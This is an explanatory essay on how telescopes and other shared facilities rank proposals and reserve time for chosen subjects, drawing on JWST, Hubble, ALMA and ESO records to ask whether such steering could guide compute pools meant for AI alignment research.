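# How shared scientific facilities steer research through access, and what this suggests for alignment compute

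## How is time on a shared scientific facility handed out?

A shared scientific facility is an expensive research instrument or computer that many outside groups use, each for a limited time. Groups usually pay nothing to use it for open research, so an allocation committee decides who gets time by ranking their requests. In fields that depend on such machines, the committee's decisions may also affect what scientists choose to study.

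Telescopes are the simplest of the four main kinds of facility. A telescope points at one patch of sky at a time, and an unused hour is lost. Even the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST, or Webb), which works day and night in space, has only about 8,800 hours a year to schedule, according to *JWST Cycle 1 GTO Proposal Submission Policies* from the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which manages the science programmes of Webb and the older Hubble Space Telescope. A particle accelerator drives a beam of particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes it into a target or another beam. One beam can feed only a few experiments, and a large team may need years to build and run one, so committees there mostly choose among whole experiments. A synchrotron is a ring in which circling electrons give off intense X-rays, which leave along many channels, or beamlines. At each beamline, a visiting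 group studies its samples for hours or days before the next group arrives. National supercomputers run many jobs at once, so their time can be divided more finely than that of the other three. Half an observation may be worth nothing, but a supercomputer centre can give everybody a little less time, and US academic supercomputers have used a formula to do this.

Compute pools are newer facilities similar to supercomputers. They consist of processors, or credits for rented cloud machines, that a government, charity or company makes available to outside researchers. A common unit is the GPU-hour, one hour's use of one graphics processor, the chip on which most AI research runs. A pool's sponsor may want to favour alignment research, which is work on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, over capability research, which mainly makes AI systems better at tasks in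 general. Older facilities have long experience with such preferences. The comparison is imperfect because an AI researcher with a grant can often rent processors elsewhere, while an astronomer turned down for time on Webb cannot rent an equivalent telescope.

### One proposal, from call to paper

Suppose a team wants 60 hours on Webb to measure the atmospheres of a few distant planets. *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026) gives the dates and numbers for a recent round, Cycle 5. STScI called for proposals on 1 August 2025 and set a deadline of 15 October. The team writes a short, anonymous science case and enters its targets and exposures in STScI's planning software.

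Staff then reject proposals that break the rules. In Cycle 5 they disqualified 75 of 2,930 for faults such as excess length, altered templates or clues to the authors' identity. They also moved 395 proposals to a different subject category to match them with suitable reviewers.

A 60-hour request for time on Webb goes to a discussion panel in its subject, while requests for 20 hours or less are decided on written grades alone. The panelists grade proposals separately, then meet to discuss and regrade only the top 30 to 35 per cent. The rest, about two-thirds, are rejected without discussion. Under the current rules, in STScI's *JWST How Your Proposal is Evaluated*, five reviewers grade each panel proposal on three equally weighted criteria: its importance within its own niche, its importance outside that niche, and whether the plan is feasible and really needs Webb. The panel has a pool of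 hours and recommends proposals in rank order until the pool runs out. Reviewers may not trim a request, so the team gets either all 60 hours or none.

The committee makes recommendations, but STScI's Director makes the final allocation. In Cycle 5, the recommendations reached her on 5 March 2026, eight days before applicants heard the results. After the allocation, staff carry out a full technical review to check whether the telescope can carry out each winning programme as written and whether it repeats earlier observations. Smaller observatories can check for technical problems sooner. At McDonald Observatory, a committee of six researchers from the University of Texas at Austin grades proposals from A to F, and the assistant director looks for technical problems on its behalf.

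Cycle 5 observing runs from July 2026 to June 2027, and schedulers place each observation according to when its target is visible. Under STScI's *JWST Key Policies*, a team with a small or medium programme has exclusive access to its data for 12 months by default after they reach the archive. Large programmes normally get no such period. If Webb observes the planets in spring 2027, other astronomers can open the files in spring 2028, whether or not the team has published. More than two and a half years can pass between the wording of a call and the first papers that outsiders write with the data, which makes it harder to find out whether a change in the call had any effect.

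Instead of relying on panels, ALMA, a radio telescope array in Chile, makes applicants review one another's proposals. Physics Today's *Research facilities strive for fair and efficient time allocation* (2024) reported that the European Southern Observatory (ESO) did the same for about half of its proposals. Some astronomers fear that such a system struggles to find knowledgeable reviewers for work outside the mainstream. Nando Patat, who runs ESO's selection process, disagrees, arguing that a large pool of applicants makes experts easier to find. This disagreement would matter for any young field that applies to an established facility.

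### Oversubscription

Oversubscription is the time applicants request divided by the time available. Say a facility has 1,000 hours and receives 100 proposals for 50 hours each, or 5,000 hours in all. Its oversubscription is 5, and it has room for 20 of the proposals.

Suppose the sponsor now reserves 200 of the hours for one subject, and 8 of the 100 proposals are on that subject. Those 8 request 400 hours, so oversubscription inside the reserve is 2, and 4 of them win. If they were of average quality, they could have expected one or two awards in open competition. The other 92 proposals request 4,600 hours and compete for 800, a ratio of 5.75. Those applicants now have a motive to relabel their proposals by describing existing work in the favoured subject's terms. If 12 of them succeed, 20 proposals compete for 4 awards inside the reserve and 80 compete for 16 outside it. The ratio is then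 5 in both places, as it was before the reserve, but the records would show that applications in the subject had more than doubled.

Real ratios of time requested to time available are often higher. In Webb's Cycle 5, applicants requested 99,782 hours and 8,009 were available, a ratio of 12.5. Hubble time is allocated in orbits of the Earth. For the telescope's next round, Cycle 34, Hamanowicz (2026), in *HST Cycle 34*, counted requests for 20,487 orbits, about 7.5 times the supply. Physics Today reported a ratio above seven for ALMA.

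These figures are a better measure of pressure on the committee than of research that never gets done, because rejected teams apply again and people are tempted to submit more proposals when the odds are poor. One astronomer told Physics Today that she writes proposals every other month. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz warn Webb's users against treating selection as a lottery, and report anecdotally that the people who submitted the most proposals in Cycle 5 had none accepted.

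### Where an outcome can be steered

The first decision is which machine to build. Webb's instruments record infrared light, so no committee can allocate time on them for radio astronomy. Budgets continue to affect which observations a machine can support throughout its life. STScI's *Hubble Space Telescope Call for Proposals Cycle 34* (2025) warned that two of Hubble's camera channels might receive minimal support and encouraged applicants to consider other instruments where they could.

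Builders and partners also negotiate guaranteed shares, which are fixed amounts or fractions of time owed in return for a contribution. NASA's *Policy 9* (2010) promised Webb's instrument teams and a few named scientists a total of 4,020 hours. This time could fill up to 49 per cent of the first cycle, 33 per cent of the second and 10 per cent of the third. For national partners, the guarantee is a minimum share of observing time over Webb's lifetime, at least 15 per cent for scientists in European Space Agency member states and 5 per cent for scientists in Canada. In Cycle 5, the European scientists won 26.5 per cent and the Canadians 5.6 per cent. The European minimum probably changed nothing that year, because Europeans win far more than 15 per cent in ordinary competition.

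People of any nationality may propose observations for Webb. However, under a notice reproduced by Cowing (2026), in *JWST Cycle 6 Call for Proposals Policy Update [China]*, teams based only in China, or only in China and the United States, can win telescope time but no funding. Telescope time may be of little use to a team that cannot pay anyone to analyse the results.

A call for proposals can invite particular kinds of work. Hubble's Cycle 34 call introduced an initiative for observations that would help plan the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a future space telescope. Hamanowicz counted 41 proposals under the initiative, 38 of them for new observations totalling 1,850 orbits, about 9 per cent of all orbits requested. The count doesn't show how many of those teams would have applied anyway. A sponsor can go further by creating a set-aside, a portion of time reserved in advance for a subject,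 a purpose or a group of users.

Telescope operators also divide the remaining time by subject and by project size. Webb's subject panels receive hours according to proposal pressure, the share of all requested time that falls in each subject. The division by project size is less noticeable. STScI's *Hubble Space Telescope Call for Proposals for Cycle 34* (2025) planned about 1,350 orbits for small and very small projects, 675 for medium ones and 675 for the largest. By Hamanowicz's tally of requests, that meant roughly 6.7, 9.3 and 7.6 orbits requested for each one planned. Medium projects faced the worst odds whatever their subject, which would have put fields whose questions naturally need projects of that size at a disadvantage.

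Facilities also score proposals differently. Webb's reviewers base a third of the grade on importance outside the proposal's niche, which presumably helps projects of wide interest. McDonald's committee considers the applicant's productivity, whereas Webb's reviewers rank proposals without knowing who wrote them. Physics Today reported that students led 12 per cent of successful Webb proposals in 2023, compared with 1 to 2 per cent before anonymous review. Other things may also have changed over that period, but the increase is large. The figures cover only who led the successful proposals, and the subjects proposed could have stayed the same.

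Finally, a facility's director may award some time outside the normal ranking, known as director's discretionary time. NASA's *Policy 6* (2010) lets STScI's Director assign up to 10 per cent of Webb's science programme this way, and mentions high-risk programmes as one use. The US National Radio Astronomy Observatory expects to award no more than 5 per cent of the time on each telescope this way, according to NRAO's *Director's Discretionary Time*. Even a small share can support a large project. STScI's *James Webb Space Telescope Director's Discretionary Time* describes a search for atmospheres on rocky planets around small stars that will take around 500 hours. In Cycle 5, programmes above 130 hours counted as large, and the ordinary competition approved only ten of them.

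### Three meanings of "shaping the agenda"

A claim that a facility shapes its field's agenda can mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

Steering can mean that a rule changes which proposals win. Comparing the requests and awards in a facility's own records can settle whether this happened. For Webb's Cycle 5, Astrobiology's *STScI Announces the JWST Cycle 5 General Observer Program* (2026) carried the institute's statement that the distribution of topics among the winners matched that among the submissions. The committee rejected more than nine in ten proposals but left the mix of broad subjects about the same.

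A rule can also change which proposals researchers write. Awards don't show this, so one has to compare submissions before and after the rule, preferably also with those at a facility that did not adopt it. There is little sign of such a change in Cycle 5 either. STScI's *Another Record Proposal Submission from JWST Observers* (2025) reports that the mix of subjects resembled that of earlier cycles. However, the subject categories are too broad to show a switch from one type of planet to another.

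The most ambitious meaning of "steer" is that access changes what researchers work on over years, including which problems they return to, which students they train, and which papers they write. Showing this requires tracking researchers over time, including those who were denied access. An astronomer who loses a round can still stay in the subject. Physics Today lists the usual options: ask for less time, try another facility, use archival data, or join a team that won. A winner may already have been committed to the subject for a decade.

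A set-aside may change who wins awards without changing the applications, if the extra awards go to groups that were already applying. It may also attract many relabelled proposals, which changes the applications but leaves the research as it was. The sponsor of an alignment compute pool presumably wants to change the research itself, but a list of awards is evidence only of a change in who wins.

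## Does ranking proposals on merit change which subjects are studied?

In Webb's Cycle 5, the winning proposals had the same mix of subjects as the submissions. STScI divides the panels' telescope time among subjects before the panels meet, which would explain the match more simply than reviewers thinking equally well of every subject.

Hubble has a similar rule, which Reid describes in *Time Allocation Strategies* (2015). STScI gave each review panel a fixed number of orbits, based half on its share of the proposals and half on its share of the orbits requested. Applicants chose their own subject category, which generally determined which panel read their proposal. In each round, about 140 scientists reviewed 1,000 to 1,100 proposals, with each panelist receiving 60 to 90. A later round had 15 panels in seven broad subjects, from one panel for the solar system to three for galaxies (STScI,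 *HST Cycle 27 Proposal Selection Procedures*).

### Time follows requests

Suppose the panels have 2,000 orbits between them, and planets account for 10 per cent of the proposals and 10 per cent of the orbits requested. The planet panel gets 200 orbits. If a discovery then makes planets far more important but nobody writes extra proposals, the panel still gets 200. If planet proposals and the orbits they request both double while the other subjects stay the same, the planet panel's share rises to 20/110, or about 364 orbits. Applicants therefore determine how much time each subject receives through the proposals they submit, while reviewers choose which teams get it.

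The rule favours subjects with small projects. If applicants request 16,000 orbits in total, eight times the supply, a subject with 10 per cent of the proposals but only 4 per cent of the orbits requested gets 7 per cent of the time. That is 140 of the 640 orbits it requested, an oversubscription of 4.6. A subject with 10 per cent of the proposals and 20 per cent of the orbits requested gets 300 of its 3,200, an oversubscription of 10.7.

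Reviewers have some freedom within these limits. A panel covers several topics and can favour one over another, and a separate committee considers the balance between subjects for the largest programmes. But Reid recommended letting community interest determine the choice of topics, and said that STScI had generally avoided emphasising particular ones in its calls for proposals.

### One ranking for all subjects

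Ranking all proposals in a single list could produce a very different mix of subjects than giving each subject its own pool of time. Suppose a facility has 1,000 hours and receives 100 proposals for 50 hours each, 10 of them about planets. It can accept 20. If each subject's pool is proportional to its number of proposals, 2 planet proposals and 18 others win. In a single list, planets would get 30 per cent of the time if reviewers placed 6 planet proposals in the top 20, and no time if they placed none there. The importance of a subject would then count, but reviewers would have to judge whether a good planet proposal is better than a good galaxy proposal, and few know both fields well.

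Observatories often merge their panels' rankings without making this comparison. When ALMA used panels, it divided each proposal's rank by the number of proposals in the panel, so third place out of 100 became 0.03, and then sorted all the results into one list. The top 15 per cent of that list contained roughly the top 15 per cent of every panel, so the mix of subjects was the same as with separate pools. ESO's *Step by step guidelines for the review*, which cover proposals submitted in September 2025, also describe one merged ranking per telescope, made after staff adjust the grades to make panels consistent. If the adjustment gives each panel the same average and spread, a panel with an outstanding batch of proposals gets no credit for it.

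In 2021 ALMA began replacing its panels with its present system, distributed peer review, in which applicants review the proposals. For two cycles it combined their rankings without correcting for subject. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) found no systematic advantage for any broad subject in those cycles. This is a weak test of a shared ranking, because each reviewer ranked ten proposals matched to their expertise and most comparisons were presumably within a single field.

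Their study, which covers more than 20,000 proposals over 13 cycles, also looks at narrower topics. Applicants label each proposal with one or two of 58 keywords. In an average cycle, 87 per cent of the keywords that applicants used appeared at least once in the top 15 per cent of the ranking, under both panels and distributed review. When the researchers used software to sort the proposals into 100 topics by their wording, the figures were 75 per cent under panels and 79 per cent under distributed review.

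These numbers offer limited reassurance, because a keyword counts as represented if just one of its proposals reaches the top group. If ALMA had chosen that group at random, a keyword with 20 proposals would have had a 96 per cent chance of appearing in it. A topic could lose half its awards and still count as represented.

Success rates for individual keywords are more informative. For some, only 6 to 10 per cent of proposals reached the top 15 per cent of the ranking, while for others 20 to 31 per cent did. These differences were similar under both systems of review. Ranking therefore appears to change the mix of topics within broad subjects, and in a consistent direction. The figures don't show whether reviewers disliked the less successful topics or those topics attracted weaker proposals.

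### Would another panel choose the same proposals?

If merit determines the ranking, two panels reading the same proposals should mostly choose the same winners. Patat (2018), in *Peer-review under review*, examined eight years of ESO records, covering 14,891 proposals and 142,289 grades that 527 reviewers gave separately before their panels met. When one reviewer put a proposal in the top quarter, another member of the same panel agreed 34 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

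Averaging several reviewers' grades makes rankings more consistent. Patat split six-member panels into two groups of three in every possible way, and found that the groups agreed on 43 per cent of the top quarter. In the middle of the ranking they agreed about 30 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. He could not compare two full panels directly, but his model predicted that they would agree on 55 per cent of the top quarter.

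The model assumes that every proposal has a true grade, the average that a very large number of reviewers would give it. Each reviewer's grade is the true grade plus a random error, converted to that reviewer's personal scale. In the best fit to ESO's records, the standard deviation of the errors is 1.7 times that of the true grades. Ignoring the personal scales, the true grade then accounts for 1/(1 + 1.7²), or about a quarter, of the variance in one reviewer's grades. Averaging six reviewers divides the error variance by six and raises the share to about two-thirds. A proposal that truly belongs in the top quarter is ranked there 64 per cent of the time. Adding reviewers would improve the results slowly. Two panels of 20 would still agree on only 70 per cent of the top quarter.

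Patat admits that the idea of a true grade is debatable, since a proposal to measure star positions during a solar eclipse would have ranked very highly in 1916 but would rank poorly today. His model nevertheless fits results from outside astronomy. The organisers of NIPS, a machine-learning conference, once gave the same 166 papers to two separate committees, and the second rejected 57 per cent of the papers that the first accepted. The model predicts almost exactly this level of disagreement for papers with three reviewers each.

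Distributed review doesn't remove the disagreement. Merrifield and Saari (2009) proposed the method in *Telescope time without tears*, after Merrifield received 113 applications to assess for ESO, and they accepted that such a process has no objectively right answer. ESO tried it in parallel with its normal committee in a round that opened in August 2018. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020) reports that 172 applicants volunteered one proposal each, and 167 finished their reviews. Eight volunteers read each proposal, and their grades had no effect on who got time.

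The researchers repeatedly drew two separate groups of three applicants from each proposal's reviewers and compared the groups' average grades. The groups agreed on about 40 per cent of the top quarter, similar to the agreement among ESO's committee members before their meeting. The two processes could still pick different winners. These applicants had also volunteered, and may have been more careful than those an observatory requires to review.

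ALMA requires its reviewers to finish, and rejects a team's proposal if the team's reviewer doesn't. Carpenter and Corvillón found that when two reviewers ranked the same pair of proposals, they put the pair in the same order 56 to 57 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. About 26 per cent of proposals were ranked first by one reviewer and last by another. Members of ALMA's old panels disagreed just as often before they met. After discussion, they agreed on 63 to 71 per cent of pairs, but they had heard one another's arguments, so the increase doesn't show that a different panel would have reached the same conclusions.

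Discussion also changes which proposals win. Reid reported that 170 of the 252 successful proposals in Hubble's Cycle 21 would have won on their preliminary grades, and the other 82 won telescope time because of the meeting.

Observatories are nonetheless giving up many of these meetings to cope with the number of proposals. Jerabkova, Patat and colleagues (March 2025) reported that ESO used distributed review only for requests under 16 hours, which took up a fifth of the allocated time. They found no significant bias by reviewers' career stage, from students to senior researchers. Later that year, the number of proposals rose by 40 per cent, and ESO raised the share of proposals under distributed review from half to about 70 per cent.

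This disagreement probably matters much less for the choice of subjects than for the fate of a particular team. Suppose reviewers as a group value one small subject's proposals half a standard deviation above the rest. With perfectly accurate grading, about 30 per cent of its proposals would reach the top 15 per cent of a shared list. With panels of six and errors as large as those in Patat's model, about 27 per cent would. Random errors largely cancel out over many proposals, so they only slightly reduce the effect of a preference that most reviewers share.

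### Does a high rank predict better results?

ALMA's study does not answer this question. Carpenter and Corvillón note that answering it would require tracking approved programmes for years and controlling for influences unrelated to the review.

One difficulty is that rejected teams get no data, so an observatory can compare only the winners, whose ranks are all fairly high. Another is that rank can affect the outcome directly. Patat explains that ESO uses rank to set scheduling priorities, so a highly ranked programme is more likely to get its observations than a lower-ranked one, and would tend to publish more even if its rank were pure luck.

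The number of papers also depends heavily on the type of project. Reid cites an analysis in which small Hubble programmes produced more papers per orbit, while papers from large programmes generally had more citations each. Large programmes also vary widely. The Hubble Deep Field, a long exposure of one patch of sky, took 150 orbits and had led to 220 papers by 2015, while SHOES, a study of distant supernovae, took 208 orbits and had led to 8. The Deep Field produced images that many astronomers could reuse, and a committee that selected for paper counts would favour this kind of project over an experiment with one specific goal.

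Many Hubble papers come from astronomers who did not win the telescope time that produced the data. Of 12,939 papers based on Hubble data, 5,076 used only archival observations, and another 1,785 combined archival observations with new ones. A panel's choices therefore affect what other astronomers can study later, sometimes including subjects that the original team did not propose.

Reid's list of individual programmes covers 17 large or special programmes, each with at least eight papers, and leaves out the small programmes that make up most of the awards. It therefore can't show how often an award leads to no paper. To measure that, an observatory would have to follow every award and allow enough time for slow projects to publish.

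The design of a trial at the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, could help answer this question. In 2024, the foundation reviewed proposals for humanities and social science grants by both distributed review and a panel. According to *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation*, it committed to funding the choices of both. Researchers could therefore later compare the grants that only one method selected. Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (2025) reported some overlap between the two sets of winners.

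### Do committees avoid risky work?

Critics of peer review often argue that it favours safe, mainstream research. Patat cites the philosopher Donald Gillies, who thinks random selection would be better because peer review stifles new ideas.

Averaging grades can have this effect even if no reviewer dislikes risk. On ESO's scale, 1 is the best grade and 5 the worst. Suppose three of six reviewers give a bold proposal 1.0, for breakthrough science, and the other three give it 3.0. Its average is 2.0, so it ranks below a solid proposal that all six graded 1.9. In the years that Patat studied, ESO partly corrected for this. It normally rejected the lowest-ranked proposals without discussion, but it discussed any whose grades varied widely. Those proposals still needed a good average grade afterwards.

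Hubble's early history gives clear evidence of a related bias against large proposals. Reid reported that in the first eight cycles, committees approved only five programmes of more than 100 orbits, which used 4.4 per cent of the time. He thinks this happened because committees like to please as many applicants as possible. A panel with 120 orbits that approves a 60-orbit programme has only half its time left for everybody else. Across many panels, the chance of success dropped sharply once a proposal asked for more than about a quarter of the panel's orbits.

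STScI gave large programmes their own allocation from Cycle 9, but the problem then moved to medium-sized ones. As the number of proposals grew, STScI went from 9 panels in Cycle 11 to 14 in Cycle 20 to limit each reviewer's workload. Each panel then had fewer orbits to award, and the practical limit on a request fell to about 35 or 40 orbits. This made medium programmes less realistic to propose, because they were too big for the panels and too small for the large-programme competition. STScI therefore reserved orbits for them too in Cycle 21. The size of a request is a poor guide to its risk, however, since a huge survey may be almost certain to produce useful data and a short observation may be unlikely to.

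An observatory may also influence how its reviewers rank proposals by encouraging certain kinds of projects. ALMA encouraged short projects in its early years and more ambitious ones by 2021. Requests for 40 to 50 hours ranked significantly better after 2021 than before, and requests under 10 hours ranked worse. Carpenter and Corvillón think the new guidance explains this better than the switch to distributed review does. If they are right, a facility can make reviewers more willing to back big projects by telling them and applicants that it wants such projects. The same approach might work for risky projects, but ALMA's experience doesn't show whether it would.

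Supporters of peer review can reply to Gillies with an argument from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, on whom both Patat and Reid draw. Kitcher argues that there is no absolute standard of which research matters, so the fairest way to set priorities is to find out what the community collectively prefers. On this view, a panel is a sample of the community, another panel would choose different proposals of similar merit, and the remedy for bias is to draw reviewers widely and replace them often, as Reid recommends. Distributed review takes this further by making almost every applicant a reviewer. As Kerzendorf and colleagues point out, it also prevents one forceful panelist from swaying a meeting. However, that panelist might have been the only one supporting an unusual idea.

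This reply answers the complaint that panels are arbitrary, but it doesn't answer Gillies. If most astronomers undervalue the same kind of work, a wider sample of them will undervalue it too. ALMA's keywords are a possible example, since the success rates of proposals under each keyword hardly changed when about 1,000 applicants replaced about 150 panelists. A lottery would remove such a bias, but it would also ignore whatever reviewers know about quality. On average, it would leave the mix of subjects as applicants submitted it, so it would not favour a neglected subject that few people propose.

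In a direct test of the charge, independent judges would rate proposals for novelty and for quality before the committee met, and researchers would then check whether novel proposals did worse than others of equal quality. Carpenter and Corvillón acknowledge that ALMA's measures of breadth do not capture new concepts or support for emerging and high-risk fields, so those measures can't replace such a test.

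### Changing who wins

Rules about who reviews a proposal have had a clearer effect on who succeeds than rankings have had on which broad subjects are studied. In Hubble's first eight cycles, panels covered narrow topics, and panelists' own proposals went to the panels they sat on. Panelists left the room while their proposals were discussed, but they still succeeded more than twice as often as other applicants. From Cycle 9, STScI set up parallel panels on broader subjects so that a panelist's proposal could go to a different group. Reid reported that panelists still did somewhat better than others in recent rounds, perhaps because STScI recruits them from a more successful group.

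Hiding applicants' names had a similar effect at ALMA. Under the old panels, astronomers who had applied in every cycle ranked above average. Their advantage began to shrink in 2019, when ALMA shuffled the names on each proposal so that reviewers could not tell who led it. It remained smaller after ALMA removed the names altogether in 2021. Carpenter and Corvillón attribute the decline mainly to anonymity, because it started before ALMA adopted distributed review. They found no significant change in how proposals led by women and men ranked, or in the range of topics near the top.

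## What happened when telescope time was reserved for chosen subjects?

Ranking leaves the choice of subject largely to applicants, but some time on Hubble and Webb has also been set aside for subjects chosen in advance. Before Hubble's launch, an advisory council named a few priorities. STScI's Directors have since given discretionary time to projects that had not won time through the normal ranking, and have asked working groups of astronomers to recommend such projects. These arrangements all changed what the telescopes observed. There is less evidence that they changed what astronomers worked on, and that evidence varies by case.

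### Priorities named before launch

In the mid-1980s, astronomers feared that Hubble might not last long, and that committees would cut large projects down to satisfy more applicants. The Space Telescope Advisory Council, which advised STScI's Director, therefore named several Key Projects. According to STScI's *The Hubble Treasury Program* (2000), written by a committee planning the telescope's second decade, the council required each Key Project to be so important that leaving it out would be a serious omission. Each also had to need a large, coordinated block of time and be feasible in the first round of observing.

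*Not Yet Imagined*, a NASA history of Hubble by Gainor (2020), describes the three subjects. One project was to measure the distance scale of the universe to within 10 per cent. Another was to study the light of quasars, which are extremely bright and distant objects, for traces of the matter between them and Earth. The third was to take long exposures of apparently empty sky in case they contained something unexpected. It used parallel time, in which one instrument records a patch of sky while another observes its own target nearby, so it took little observing time from other users.

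The council chose only the subjects of the Key Projects. Teams submitted proposals in response to Hubble's first call, and the ordinary allocation committee reviewed them. The distance project eventually received 330 orbits and the quasar project 158, together about 2 per cent of the 22,328 orbits that committees awarded in Hubble's first eight cycles. Projects of under 30 orbits averaged about 8 orbits each, so the distance project received as much time as about 40 of them.

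The council had also recommended dividing time about equally between small, medium and large projects, and every call for proposals invited large ones. Even so, only five large projects won time in those eight cycles, and two of them were Key Projects. General encouragement therefore achieved little, while both of the chosen subjects that needed a large award got one. Naming those subjects may not be the reason, since the council could have picked the two projects most likely to win anyway. Encouragement also seems to have worked better at ALMA.

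The planning committee's members disagreed about why large projects did so badly. Some thought the effort of writing the proposals put people off, others blamed the review committees, and others thought good ideas for large projects were scarce. But they agreed to recommend giving large projects 20 to 30 per cent of Hubble's orbits in the second half of its life, with separate reviewers. Any orbits left over would return to the general competition. STScI's plan for Cycle 34 gave the largest projects a quarter of the orbits, far more than they won in the first eight cycles, although the size categories don't match exactly.

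### From a priority to a number

Galaxies move apart as the universe expands, and the more distant ones recede faster. The Hubble constant, H₀, expresses this relationship:

speed = H₀ × distance

Astronomers give H₀ in kilometres per second per megaparsec (about 3.3 million light-years). A larger constant means the galaxies reached their present distances sooner, so the universe is younger. Before Hubble's launch, estimates of the constant ranged from 50 to 100, and estimates of the universe's age ranged from 10 to 20 billion years. Astronomers could measure a galaxy's speed from how its motion shifts the colour of its light, but its distance was much harder to measure.

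The Key Project team looked for Cepheids, stars that brighten and fade in a regular cycle. Astronomers can work out a Cepheid's true brightness from the length of its cycle, then compare this with how bright it looks to find its distance. If two Cepheids have the same cycle and one looks 100 times fainter, it is 10 times as far away.

Hubble could detect Cepheids only in fairly near galaxies, where motions unrelated to the expansion of the universe cause larger errors in the estimated constant. If the constant is 72 kilometres per second per megaparsec, a galaxy 20 megaparsecs away recedes at 1,440 kilometres per second because of expansion. An additional motion of 300 kilometres per second would make the estimate wrong by about a fifth. At 100 megaparsecs, the same motion would cause an error of only about 4 per cent. The team therefore used the Cepheid distances to calibrate four other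 methods that work farther out.

The team began before astronauts corrected the flaw in Hubble's main mirror. In 1993, it estimated that the galaxy M81 was 11 million light-years away, with an uncertainty of 10 per cent. After the repair, its early results for the constant were puzzling because they implied a universe younger than its oldest stars. In 1999, as the project was finishing, the team announced a value of 70, again with an uncertainty of 10 per cent. *Measuring the Hubble Constant with the Hubble Space Telescope*, by the project's leaders (Freedman, Kennicutt and Mould, 2010), later gave the result as 72 ± 8, based on Cepheids in some 25 galaxies. That is an uncertainty of 11 per cent, close to the council's target. The result ended a long period in which the distances of galaxies were uncertain by a factor of two.

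This is a strong result for 330 orbits, but weak evidence that the priority changed anyone's research, because astronomers had already worked on the problem for decades. Freedman and colleagues recall that the project's first leader, Marc Aaronson, was lecturing in 1985 about how long and difficult the work had been. The council gave people who were already interested much better data and enough time to finish.

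The award may have helped keep some of them in the subject. Freedman was still measuring the constant in 2019, when her group used red giant stars and obtained 69.8. A rival group obtained 74 with Cepheids, while observations of the early universe led to a prediction of 67. Gainor says this disagreement may mean that something is missing from the standard picture of the universe. It has given astronomers a new problem, although other telescopes and later Hubble projects contributed to it as well as the Key Project.

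### The Hubble Deep Field

STScI's Director used discretionary time for the 150-orbit Deep Field of 1995. The Director, rather than an outside team, set the goal of recording the faintest objects the telescope could detect. Astronomers chose a patch of sky free of bright stars and nearby galaxies. A second field, in the southern sky, followed in 1998, and together the two used 314 orbits.

Long exposures of apparently empty sky were already a Key Project, and *Science Program of the Hubble Space Telescope*, which set out Hubble's observing plans, had listed unknown types of objects among the things that deep surveys would reveal. The Director added much more time for a single patch of sky. Nobody lost a ranked award as a direct result, since up to 10 per cent of Hubble's time was already reserved for the Director, but the same 314 orbits could have supported about 38 typical small projects.

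The first image showed almost 3,000 galaxies, according to ESA's *Background Science*. The most distant ones looked smaller and more irregular than those nearby, which astronomers took as evidence that galaxies form when smaller pieces merge. ESA says astronomers observed the second field partly to check whether the first was unusual.

Teams normally had a year of exclusive access to their Hubble data, which would have kept the 1995 field's data from other astronomers until 1996. STScI instead released the data almost immediately. It also processed the images and explained them well enough for astronomers outside the project to use them at once, and those astronomers could apply for money to do so. Observers at the Keck telescopes in Hawaii and at other observatories then measured the distances to galaxies that the image had revealed.

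Those follow-up observations are good evidence that the Deep Field changed what other astronomers did, since no one could have requested time to measure a particular galaxy before anyone knew it existed. Time on large ground-based telescopes is also scarce, so the Director's decision in effect influenced how other observatories used theirs. However, many of these astronomers presumably studied distant galaxies already and would otherwise have observed different ones. The evidence is therefore clearer that researchers changed projects within the subject than that new researchers entered it.

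The quick release probably increased the effect, but the image was also unusually deep, and STScI had supplied processed data and offered funding. The Key Projects show why these causes are hard to separate. Their teams had the usual year of exclusive access, yet STScI still considered their data extremely valuable to other researchers. A clean test would compare two similar fields, with data from one released immediately and data from the other released after a year.

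STScI's planning committee found that papers from large projects received at least three times as many citations per orbit as those from typical small and medium ones, and that the most-cited papers from smaller projects often used data from the large ones. These figures support the case for sharing data, but they come from a few projects that astronomers had picked for their importance, so they can't show that making an average small project larger would have tripled its influence.

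### Overruling the committee

Discretionary time can also go to a team that the allocation committee has rejected. In the 1990s, two groups were using type Ia supernovae, a kind of exploding star, to measure how the expansion of the universe had changed. These supernovae are bright enough to be seen much farther away than Cepheids. Astronomers found them with telescopes on the ground, but Hubble could separate a supernova's light from its galaxy's more cleanly.

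Gainor recounts that Hubble's committee turned down an application from Saul Perlmutter's group. Most of the observations could be made from the ground, and even Robert Kirshner, a senior member of the rival group, at first thought Hubble was unnecessary. In January 1996, Perlmutter asked STScI's director, Robert Williams, for discretionary time. Williams offered time to both groups because he thought Hubble's data would be better.

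In 1998, the groups reported that distant supernovae were dimmer than expected. Astronomers soon accepted the explanation that the universe's expansion is speeding up, and members of both groups shared the 2011 Nobel Prize in Physics. Kirshner later changed his mind about the telescope, citing its sharper images and the precise timing possible above the weather.

The Director's discretionary time improved the evidence on a question that both groups were already studying, mainly with other telescopes. It may also have made an astonishing result easier to believe. Gainor doesn't suggest that either group would have stopped without Hubble. The committee's decision was reasonable on its own terms, since it had to compare the application with others that only Hubble could carry out.

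### From the Director's choice to working groups

STScI lists 15 special initiatives for Hubble and Webb between 1998 and 2023, most of which involved working groups or advisory committees of outside astronomers. The Ultra Deep Field of 2003–4 and the Frontier Fields programme, which a working group considered in 2012, followed the Deep Field. Other groups advised on the solar system, Jupiter's moon Europa, fundamental physics and the sources of gravitational waves. Three initiatives concerned exoplanets (planets that orbit other stars) or the TESS satellite that searches for them.

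A working group brings in more expertise than a Director has alone, but STScI can choose the broad subject before the group meets. In 2023, it set up a group of 12 to find the best use of Hubble and Webb for exoplanets (Redfield, Batalha and colleagues, 2024, *Report of the Working Group on Strategic Exoplanet Initiatives*). The group was not choosing between exoplanets and other subjects, such as black holes.

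The Director accepted its recommendation, which led to a 500-hour Webb search for atmospheres on rocky planets around small, cool stars called M dwarfs. STScI also committed up to 250 Hubble orbits and expected the programme to run from 2024 to early 2027. The Webb hours come from the Director's discretionary time, and would use about a fifth of the maximum allowed if spread over three years. Any immediate loss would therefore fall mainly on other discretionary projects, such as urgent observations or risky ideas, rather than on teams in the normal competition.

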